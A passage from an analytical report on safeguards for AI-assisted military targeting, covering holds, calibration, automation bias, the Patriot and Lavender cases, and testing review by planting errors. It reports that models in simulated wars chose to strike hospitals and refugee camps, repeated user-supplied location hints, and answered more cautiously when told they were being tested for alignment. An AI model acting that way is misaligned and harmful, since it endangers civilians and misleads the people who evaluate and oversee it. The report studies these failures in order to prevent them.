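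Whoever resolves a doubt should enter their name, the time, the evidence and the reason. The reason should be specific enough for the next reader to check, such as "The 3 March image shows fuel tanks at the north building, and patients use the south gate", rather than just "Confirmed".

### When to flag and when to hold

A flag delays the user by a few seconds, but a hold could last for days. Holds therefore make sense when a doubt could mean the point is on the wrong building or on a protected site. Flags are enough for doubts about details that wouldn't change which building it is or how the building is used. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

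| Doubt | Response | Who may clear it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spellings of a name, same coordinates | Flag | The user | Seconds |
| One blurred image, but another recent one is clear | Flag | The user | Minutes |
| No error value or no origin | Hold | A certified analyst who measures the position again | Hours |
| Error region overlaps a protected site | Hold | An analyst with independent evidence of which building is meant, plus a legal adviser | Hours to days |
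| Records disagree about the building or its use | Hold | An analyst who wrote neither record | Hours to days |
| Last observation too old for that type of site | Hold | An analyst with a recent image and other evidence of present use | Hours to days |

The person who nominated a target should not be able to lift the hold on it. Lifting a hold should also require new information, since a second look at the same record will usually produce the same answer. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike, so those alerts worked as flags rather than holds.

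### Why people ignore warnings

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are wrong, and that software that flags wrong records has the same error rates as the change-detection software in the earlier example. It will flag 108 records, of which only 9 are wrong. If the false alarms lead people to dismiss 90% of flags regardless of what the record contains, about nine of the ten errors will be missed.

Medicine has the best measurements of how often people override software warnings, because prescribing software logs each warning and what the doctor did next. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode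 53% of about 157,000 alerts. Nanji and colleagues judged only about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. A high override rate therefore includes sound decisions to dismiss poor alerts as well as dangerous habitual dismissals.

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested something close to a hold in a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians. Their software blocked most orders that combined a blood thinner with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these blocks, compared with 14% under the hospitals' usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. The trial is good evidence that holds change behaviour more than usual practice, and that the delays they cause can do harm.

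These rates may not apply to targeting. Doctors often learn within days whether ignoring a warning hurt the patient, while targeting staff may never learn who was in a building. With less feedback, they could well ignore more warnings than doctors do.

A second test can make warnings more believable. If it is independent of the first and has the same error rates, about 18 records will fail both tests, and 8 of those will be wrong. Dropping the other 90 flags would let through about two of the ten errors instead of one. It is safer to keep all the flags and have analysts check the 18 first, then the 90.

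### Calibration and abstention

Software needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty to decide which records to hold. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Confidence scores need to be calibrated, but they also need to distinguish reliable detections from unreliable ones. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Defense Department data show that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. A system with that record could attach 60% to every detection and be perfectly calibrated, but users could not tell which detections were more likely to be right. Scores of 95% for a tank in open desert and 30% for a shape under trees would be more useful, provided that detections of each kind were correct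 at those rates.

Abstention means that the model declines to answer when its confidence is too low. Designers have to choose between more answers and more accurate ones. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which judged reliability from text, accepted practically every answer from one model, although only 52% were right. With another model, it accepted just 1.8% of the correct answers. A new method that also checks the positions of objects in the image did better, allowing 2.2 times as many answers as a simpler geometric check at a target accuracy of 60%. However, 60% accuracy is far too low for telling a depot from a clinic.

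A form that requires an answer can unintentionally prevent a model from abstaining. In *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), models declined to name a building in 43.6% of responses when the form allowed it, but in only 1.6% when the form required an answer. If a database requires a building name, a model will usually supply one even when it cannot identify the building.

### Conformal prediction

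Conformal prediction produces a set or region that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For positions, it can work like this:

1. Take 199 records whose true positions analysts have established independently.
2. Divide each record's actual error by its stated CE90.
3. Sort the 199 ratios and take the 180th smallest, since 180 is 90% of 199 + 1.
4. Multiply a new record's CE90 by that ratio to get the radius of its circle.

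If the ratio is 1.6, a record with a CE90 of 50 metres gets a circle with a radius of 80 metres. Such circles contain the true location at least 90% of the time on average, and the method doesn't assume that errors follow a normal distribution. In this example, the method would also correct for stated errors that are too small.

The same idea works for choosing between buildings. For each test record, the software calculates 1 minus the probability it gave to the true building, then finds the 90% cut-off in the same way. If the cut-off is 0.75, the set for a new record includes every building with a probability of at least 25%. In the earlier example, the depot 20 metres from the point had a probability of 68% and the clinic 60 metres away had 32%. The set would contain both, so the record should go on hold.

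The guarantee holds only if the new records resemble the test records, as if someone had shuffled them all together. War breaks this condition because jamming makes satellite navigation less accurate, smoke hides landmarks, families move into empty buildings, and the enemy disguises vehicles. Under the circular normal model, a circle that contained the true location 90% of the time in tests will contain it only 64% of the time if errors grow by half, and 44% if they double. Statisticians can adjust for some changes by giving more weight to test records that resemble the new ones, but only if they know what has changed.

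If the software ranks records by how likely they are to be military targets and recommends the top ones, it will tend to pick records whose probability it has overestimated. A guarantee that holds for the whole database may then fail for the target list.

The 90% is also an average over all records. If nine in ten records describe military sites and the rest describe protected ones, the sets could contain the correct answer 94% of the time for military sites but only 50% for protected ones. Designers should therefore set a separate cut-off for schools, hospitals and homes, which requires enough test records of each.

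### How well models locate places

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could help staff work out where a photograph was taken or whether it shows the place described in a record. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they often recognised the region but were much less reliable at identifying the building.

*From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,152 street images from 396 cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct answers, naming the right country 92% of the time and the right city 44% of the time, with a median error of 4.2 kilometres. Its median error was 150 kilometres on photographs of businesses and other places in the United States, many of them taken indoors. Models generally did better in North America and western Europe than in places with less training data. Confidence was a poor guide for comparing models, since Gemini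 2.5 Pro reported much higher confidence than OpenAI's o3 for similar results. Even with web search tools, the best of 13 models in *Where on Earth?* (2025) averaged 56% accuracy on 810 images.

Zhang and Wang's test is closer to what a targeting check would require. They showed five models a street photograph and the name of a place, and asked whether the photograph was taken within 150 metres of that place. When the correct answer was no, the named place was between 150 metres and 6 kilometres away. The fourth column below follows from the sensitivity and bias figures they report, but does not appear in their paper.

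| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False claims accepted at 150–300 metres | False acceptances with confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 35% | 79% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 13% | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44% | 19% | 26% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 61% | 72% | 65% |

If half of all claims are true and the false ones are a street or two off, a "yes" from Gemini raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to only 54%, and a "yes" from Claude Opus 5 raises it to 58%. Only Claude Opus 5's confidence would help to filter out errors. The models accepted just 5% of claims when the researchers swapped in a photograph from another continent, so they were using the images.

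In a second experiment, Zhang and Wang asked the models where the photograph was taken and told them it was near a named landmark, which was true but imprecise. At sites where models usually failed without the hint, the typical answer was as far from the true location as the landmark was, at least for landmarks within 3 kilometres. Many models repeated the landmark as their answer. Warning them that the user might be mistaken made them do this less often, but it improved accuracy only where the image had enough clues. Making them fill in a checklist of visual evidence didn't help.

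The photographs came from busy, walkable parts of tourist cities, and the models saw no map or coordinates. Results for satellite images could be better or worse, and stronger models have appeared since. But the models repeated hints, which is a good reason not to ask a model whether an image matches the recorded location. Staff should ask what the image shows, without giving the location, and accept "unknown" as an answer.

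A model's explanation of a location is also weak evidence. *GeoRC* (2026) found that even the best models invented road signs and labelled buildings as particular industrial complexes in another country. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a system that confused Kazakhstan with Kyrgyzstan. Once it had chosen Kazakhstan, it interpreted most later evidence to fit.

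Training can improve a model's stated confidence, but perhaps without making it depend more on the visual evidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for what it sees and how it reasons, then combines them with the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A score of 0.3 for seeing and 0.9 for reasoning gives 0.45, where a simple average would give 0.6, so a high reasoning score can't fully offset a low visual score. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's written reasoning and found that its confidence in what it saw barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases. After VL-Calibration training, the figure rose to between 70% and 79%. Confidence that doesn't respond to the evidence may match accuracy on the test images but not on new ones.

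### Models in simulated targeting decisions

A model that has located a hospital and recognised it as one might still recommend attacking it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each one, six copies of one model played different countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one country chose such a strike in 17% of the Gemini runs, about a third of the GPT-4o runs and 67% of the LLaMA runs.

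The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the experiment tested whether models would choose to attack civilians, not whether they would mistake a location. Even LLaMA averaged only 3.5 civilian strikes per run of up to 252 choices, but a system that ranks 1,000 targets also makes many choices. Labelling a protected site doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it, so a hold should be a fixed rule outside the model that the model cannot lift.

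*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945. The models' recommendations complied with the law between 31% and 92% of the time, and 27% of the violations involved targeting protected sites. Replacing 40% of the facts with conflicting reports lowered the tactical score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.84 to 0.48, while removing 40% of the information lowered it only to 0.74. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction. When a lot of information was missing, they often relied on simple comparisons, such as troop numbers, instead of becoming cautious or asking for clarification.

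The scores need some caution because the three language models that assigned them, using checklists written by legal experts, were among the nine models tested. The tactical score also gives no points for waiting or asking a question, so a model that sensibly held back might have scored badly. The observation that models pick one report is more useful here, because it suggests that an agent combining intelligence may hide the disagreements that should trigger a hold. Asking models to reason first raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which is worth having but too small to replace a hold.

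Test results may also make models look more careful than they are in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence telling them they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The experiment did not cover choosing targets, but anyone who tests targeting software should avoid announcing the test in the prompt.

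### The tools added to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and tightened its reviews before strikes. Hindustan Times quotes a person familiar with the tools as saying they look for "factors that would disqualify a target", and Zee News reports that the tools have already found some anomalies.

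These changes address real weaknesses, since a search of public sources might have found the Minab school. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Even if Maven identifies a building as a school, another program could still show it as a barracks unless someone updates the original entry.

From the public descriptions, the checks seem to flag a doubtful target rather than put it on hold. Officials stress that Maven doesn't remove targets on its own, and none of the reports mentions a block that a named person must lift. The reports also don't give the number of real anomalies, missed errors or false alarms. If the tools mostly rely on the same intelligence that produced the original error, they may repeat it. Staff also have more reason to trust Maven now that it makes some of these checks, so they need to know which errors it misses.

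### The argument over mandatory holds

Holds let some military targets escape. If the 108 flags in the earlier example became holds and each took an hour to resolve, ten analysts would need about 11 hours. Ninety-nine of those records are good, and if they all describe fixed buildings, the attacker loses almost nothing by waiting. But if half of those targets are gone by the time analysts clear them, the attacker loses about 50 military targets to avoid as many as nine wrong strikes. If the lost targets include missile launchers firing on a city, the holds could lead to much more harm than they prevent.

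The targets most likely to escape are often the ones with the most recent information. If a drone is watching a launcher, the observation is current, so only doubts about the launcher's position or identity would put it on hold. In urgent cases, a senior commander could be allowed to release a single target from the hold after recording what is known about it and the likely consequences of waiting. The commander would still be legally required to verify the target. If commanders used this release every day, the hold would in practice be only a warning, and this would be visible in the log.

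Clearing holds also takes staff. At the pace of 300 to 500 targets a day that US forces reached in Iran, the same error rates would produce about 32 to 54 holds a day. Four to seven analysts could clear them if each hold took an hour. Some holds would take much longer, for instance when clouds hide the site, but that is still a small number of analysts for a force that can strike hundreds of targets a day.

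Pressure for speed may still discourage the use of holds. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. If a force moves in this direction, holds will be more disruptive because each one interrupts a faster process, but they will also be more necessary because a hold may be the only time a person looks at the record.

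Another objection is that withholding recommendations near schools gives an enemy a reason to park launchers beside them. The hold should give the enemy only a delay, because it ends once someone establishes that the target is the launcher and not the school. Commanders then assess the expected harm to the children next door as they would for any other target. An enemy who moves a launcher from school to school every hour could still exploit the delay. The best answer is better measurement. If a point has a CE90 of 10 metres, a school 40 metres away can be ruled out as the target almost immediately, provided the observation is current and nobody has made a gross error.

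Holds can also create false confidence. In the example, 892 records pass without a hold, and one of them is wrong. Users may assume that someone has verified all 892. The display should list which checks the software ran and which it couldn't run, so that users don't mistake a record without a hold for a confirmed one.

The case for mandatory holds is very strong for fixed sites, where delay does little harm and old records are common. For moving targets, it depends on how quickly staff can resolve the doubt, and there must be a way to lift the hold in an emergency. After a serious mistake, holds should also extend beyond single records. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the lack of any US rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. After Minab, such a pause could have been limited to fixed sites that analysts had classified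 years earlier and never reassessed, while strikes on recently verified targets continued.

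## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

A reviewer resolving a hold can't tell that a record is wrong if they see only the record the software used. If 2% of the records that look sound are wrong before review, 2% of the approved ones will be wrong too. Neither training nor a second signature from someone looking at the same screen can remove this limit.

Some errors do leave traces in the record, and a careful reader can find them.

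| Error | Can a reviewer catch it from the record alone? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The point is in a lake or the wrong province | Usually, if the screen shows a map | The map |
| The last observation is ten years old | Yes, if the screen shows its date | The date |
| Two entries disagree about the building | Only if the software shows both | The second entry |
| An accurate coordinate marks the building next door | No | A new identification of the building |
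| A barracks has become a school | No | A recent image and local information |
| A person has left the house | No | A current observation |

### How long a review takes

A single reviewer checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, enough to read the category, date and position. A reviewer who also had to open a recent image, compare it with the one behind the original classification, search a school register and write down a reason might need half an hour per target. At that rate, 1,000 targets would take 500 person-hours, or 42 people working 12-hour shifts without a break. The later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day in Iran would take 13 to 21 people on the same shifts.

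Half an hour is a rough guess, and some sites would need days. But for fixed sites, as with clearing holds, reviewers are short of time largely because of staffing decisions. Extra reviewers help less with a vehicle that will be gone in ten minutes, because they can divide the list but can't make a single check much faster.

### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers who have the right information may still fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. The first is an error of commission, such as approving a school as a target because the software labels it a depot, and the second is an error of omission, such as assuming that a record without a warning must be sound. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

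*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

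Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. That may be right, but participants answered only 53% of the practice rounds correctly, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to change their answers when advised.

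In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

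The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish this because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025. Many people started using AI between those years.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% of these rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The comparison includes about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to count people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

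In both experiments, the aircraft was on the screen with a guide to compare it against, so participants could see for themselves that the advice was wrong. Someone reviewing an old barracks record often has no such picture. The experiments also didn't measure errors of omission, which may matter more for stale records. Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence and assumed there was no problem when it didn't.

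Experiments with serving personnel come closer to real targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a military decision-support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

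This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers simply obey software. It is weaker evidence on whether they would notice a bad record, because people can trust a machine less than a human analyst and still trust both too much. Extra detail could also be dangerous here, because detail from the same stale record makes a recommendation more convincing but no more likely to be right.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a smaller experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched short films of a person approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of an object-recognition program, which could be right or wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions, although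 an experiment with 81 people could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the person for themselves.

The cadets ignored the labels but still made mistakes. In one set of films, they did much worse when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. If the researchers used an ordinary logit model, their estimates for the sharper footage imply that the cadets were right about 93% of the time when he carried the rifle and 29% when he carried the camera. Correct labels could have helped them, but there is no sign that they did.

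None of these experiments tested people over a long shift in which nearly all the recommendations were correct, and automation bias could well be worse in those conditions. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch half of the errors, 5% of all recommendations are errors that get through. If it is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, the figure is 0.9%. But in the second case the reviewers lower the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so a force that relies on them as a safeguard is mistaken.

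### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system whose software classifies approaching objects and recommends when to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how people worked with the system. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

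The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Tornado's descent matched the Patriot software's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification equipment didn't respond, most likely because of a power fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as a missile coming straight at them.

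The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. The British inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

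Hawley traces the crews' automation bias to decisions others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training relied on rote drills and never included this finding. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

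The number of friendly aircraft made matters worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. If software mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would be false. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they could also tell false alarms from real ones.

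The Patriot crew had a much better excuse for deciding quickly than staff reviewing a building would have. They believed a missile was about to hit them, and wrongly holding fire could have killed them. Reviewers face no such threat from a school that an old record lists as a barracks. But a few more seconds would probably have exposed the Patriot error, while looking at an outdated record for longer does not correct it.

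### The Lavender reports

The most serious public allegations of weak review concern Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected fighters. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* cited anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). Another, called "B.", described a check of "just a few seconds" (Common Dreams). Sources quoted by Ynetnews said the military approved extensive use of the system after a random sample suggested it was right 90% of the time.

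If that 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. One person would need about 206 hours to review all 37,000 at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Checking that the target is male can catch an error only when the software has marked a woman. It wouldn't catch a man with the wrong name or phone number, and it doesn't check the location.

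The location could go out of date after the approval. Sources told +972 Magazine that there was sometimes a substantial delay between a home alert from the phone-tracking tool "Where's Daddy?" and the bombing, and that some strikes hit houses the target had already left. For example, if a man has a 20% chance of going out in any given hour, there is a 49% chance that he has left within three hours. His family may still be inside. An approval based on a phone alert should therefore expire quickly, and renewing it should require a new observation.

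The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

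| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The military has a database that combines intelligence on suspected fighters | The IDF |
| Military directives require analysts to examine each target independently | The IDF |
| A tool can report when a marked person enters a particular place | Human Rights Watch confirmed the function but not the technical details |
| The system marked up to 37,000 people | Anonymous sources |
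| Some reviews took about 20 seconds or less | Anonymous sources, one of whom gave the 20-second figure |
| The system was wrong about 10% of the time | Anonymous sources describing an unpublished sample |
| Strikes hit homes after the target had left | Anonymous sources |

The two accounts conflict less over review times than they seem to, because the IDF's statement describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. A force can require independent examination while its staff spend 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

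There is some evidence against the 20-second claim. Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They say the system's use instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the failing would be more a policy decision than automation bias, since commanders would have known roughly how often the system was wrong.

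RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reasonably argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military lets outsiders examine its systems. The 20-second figure is best read as one officer's account of their own work. It may well be true, but it isn't an average for the whole force.

### What people add to a review

Human reviewers can use knowledge that the database doesn't contain. A reviewer who grew up in the region may know that a walled compound with rows of painted lines is probably a school, and one who has worked with aid groups may recognise a clinic's generator. Reviewers can also refuse to approve a strike, and a court can hold them responsible if they approve one recklessly.

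In the best-known case of someone catching a machine error, a Soviet satellite system for nuclear warning reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radar, an independent source, had not confirmed them.

People noticed the errors behind some of the worst strikes on the wrong building. An intelligence officer doubted the location of the Belgrade target, an operator over Kunduz found the real target with his camera, and an analyst recorded changes at the Minab school in 2019. None of these observations stopped the attack. The main problem in these cases was getting the information to someone who would act on it.

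Human reviewers can also introduce errors. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A rule that always lets people overrule the software would not have prevented this. It is safer to let either the person or the software stop an attack, and to require more evidence when they disagree.

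### Whether review mainly shifts blame

Critics argue that the reviewer's main function is to take the blame. If software proposes 1,000 targets and a tired captain approves them, an investigation can find that the captain failed to check them, even though nobody gave the captain the time or images to do it. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become a procedure when recommendations arrive too fast for people to question them. Hawley makes the related point that Patriot operators largely did what their training and organisation had taught them.

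The officer can also blame the software for the target, while the company blames the officer for approving it. This could follow from "moral buffering", which Dobos and colleagues describe as people feeling less guilty about a decision because they share it with a machine. Their experiment didn't find that labels changed decisions, so it doesn't support this worry, but it involved no real deaths or blame.

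This criticism is right about a review in which someone only reads the record and signs it. It is much weaker against one in which the reviewer can obtain new information and stop the strike. The presence of a person is a poor test of meaningful review, because both kinds of review involve one. A better test is whether that person could have found out that the supposed barracks was a school, and what would have happened if they had said so.

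### Remedies for weak review

Giving reviewers separate access to fresh imagery directly addresses the first limit, because the images could contradict the record. Reviewers should get a recent image of every fixed site by default, whether or not they suspect an error. The Patriot inquiry supports the general idea, since it found that a wider air picture would probably have helped. No experiment described here compares targeting reviewers with and without fresh images, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Reviewers also need the training and time to interpret the images.

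In one procedure, the reviewer records what the building appears to be from the image before seeing what the software calls it. Both aircraft experiments used this order, and most participants didn't abandon their first answer for bad advice. But neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show that the order made the difference.

The reviewer in a targeting office would still know that every image came from a target list. To keep that from influencing the answer, the force could mix in images of ordinary schools, clinics and warehouses. If these made up one image in five, the number of reviews would rise by a quarter. The software should save the reviewer's first answer, so that the reviewer can't quietly change it to match the record, and put the target on hold if the two conflict.

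There is indirect support for assigning a reviewer to argue that a proposed target is civilian. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage people to question the system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The reviewer's role could easily become a formality, especially if the same person objects to every target and colleagues learn to ignore them. Like the red team recommended after the Kabul strike, the reviewer needs access to new information. It would also help to require the reviewer to name the evidence that would settle the question, and to rotate the role every few shifts.

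A force could cap the number of targets each reviewer handles per shift. If a 12-hour shift leaves nine hours for reviews after breaks and handovers, a reviewer who spends half an hour on each record can finish 18. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would then take 56 people. Under the cap, the force could hire them or attack fewer targets, but it couldn't cut each review to 86 seconds. No direct experimental evidence supports a particular number, and a cap achieves little if the reviewer spends the half hour rereading the old record.

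A cap also has a drawback when an enemy is using many launchers. Separate reviewers could check these urgent targets, so that reviewing buildings that have stood for ten years doesn't take time away from them.

Shereshevsky gives another reason to limit volume, although he doesn't propose this cap. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike every target. In his example, a human-led process might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if reviewers caught every error, destruction could increase greatly. His argument is theoretical rather than based on measurements, and he acknowledges that some states might seek widespread destruction even without the software.

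A reviewer needs the authority to stop a recommendation without first proving that the building is civilian, because missing proof is often the reason for the refusal. Only new evidence should reverse that decision, and the reviewer's commander should not be able to punish an honest refusal. An officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to supply more targets in Gaza. People under such pressure may approve a doubtful record even when the rules allow them to refuse it.

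Reviewers can misuse or overuse their authority to refuse. A reviewer who refuses everything protects nobody if commanders respond by bypassing the review. Each refusal should therefore include a reason and the check that would resolve the doubt, such as an image of the south gate on a weekday morning. A lack of refusals can also indicate a problem. If 1% of records are wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, the chance of 1,000 approvals in a row is less than 1%, so a team with that history is probably missing errors or feels unable to refuse.

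## Testing the safeguards, keeping records and assigning responsibility

If a team approves every target, an outsider can't tell from its log whether it checked them carefully or barely checked them. The outsider can find out by having testers plant known errors in exercise data and count how many reach the approved list. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using X-ray software that adds images of guns and knives to scans of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

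A parliamentary committee, an inspector general or an ally could demand such a test, because it doesn't require a real target list.

### Planting known errors

The testers start with exercise records for a region where they can check locations in person, such as a few districts of the force's own country. They alter some of the records, seal a list of the changes, and send the full set through the software and the staff in the usual way. They must keep the set separate from the live database so that the planted errors don't enter the data used for real targeting.

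| Planted error | How testers make it | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted point | Move it 40, 150 or 500 metres and leave the stated CE90 alone | A new measurement |
| Truncated grid | Cut a ten-figure reference to six and pad it with zeros | A check of origin and format |
| Missing error value | Delete the CE90 | An automatic hold |
| Base turned into a school | Give a school the record of the base that used to be there | A recent image or a school register |
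| No error | Leave most records as they are | Nothing (a hold here is a false alarm) |

Testers can base test records on real sites whose use has changed. Fort Ord, a US Army base in California, closed in 1994, and a state university opened on part of the site in 1995. A test record that described the campus as the barracks of 1990 would have correct coordinates and a convincing old image. Staff must be able to find the site's current use in some available source, because a test that nobody could pass would not show how well they check records.

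The test needs three runs: the software alone, the staff without the software's warnings, and both together. The first two results aren't enough to calculate the third, because staff who trust the software may search less carefully when it is on. Suppose the software alone catches 240 of 300 planted errors and the staff alone catch 180. If their misses were independent, 24 errors would get past both. But if staff using the software find only a quarter of the 60 errors it missed, 45 get through. A buyer can't work out how many errors will get past both from the supplier's figure of 80%, which covers only the software.

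An error counts as caught only if the faulty record never reaches the approved list. If the software flags the record and the user dismisses the flag, the software and user together have missed the error.

The same exercise can give a rough estimate of the number of errors that nobody planted. If the software finds 40 genuine errors in the unaltered records, and staff working separately find 30, including 20 that the software also found, the staff have found half of what the software found. Assuming they also found half of all the errors, there are about 60. The software and staff together found 50, so about 10 are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because software and staff who rely on the same old images tend to miss the same errors.

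### How many planted errors are enough

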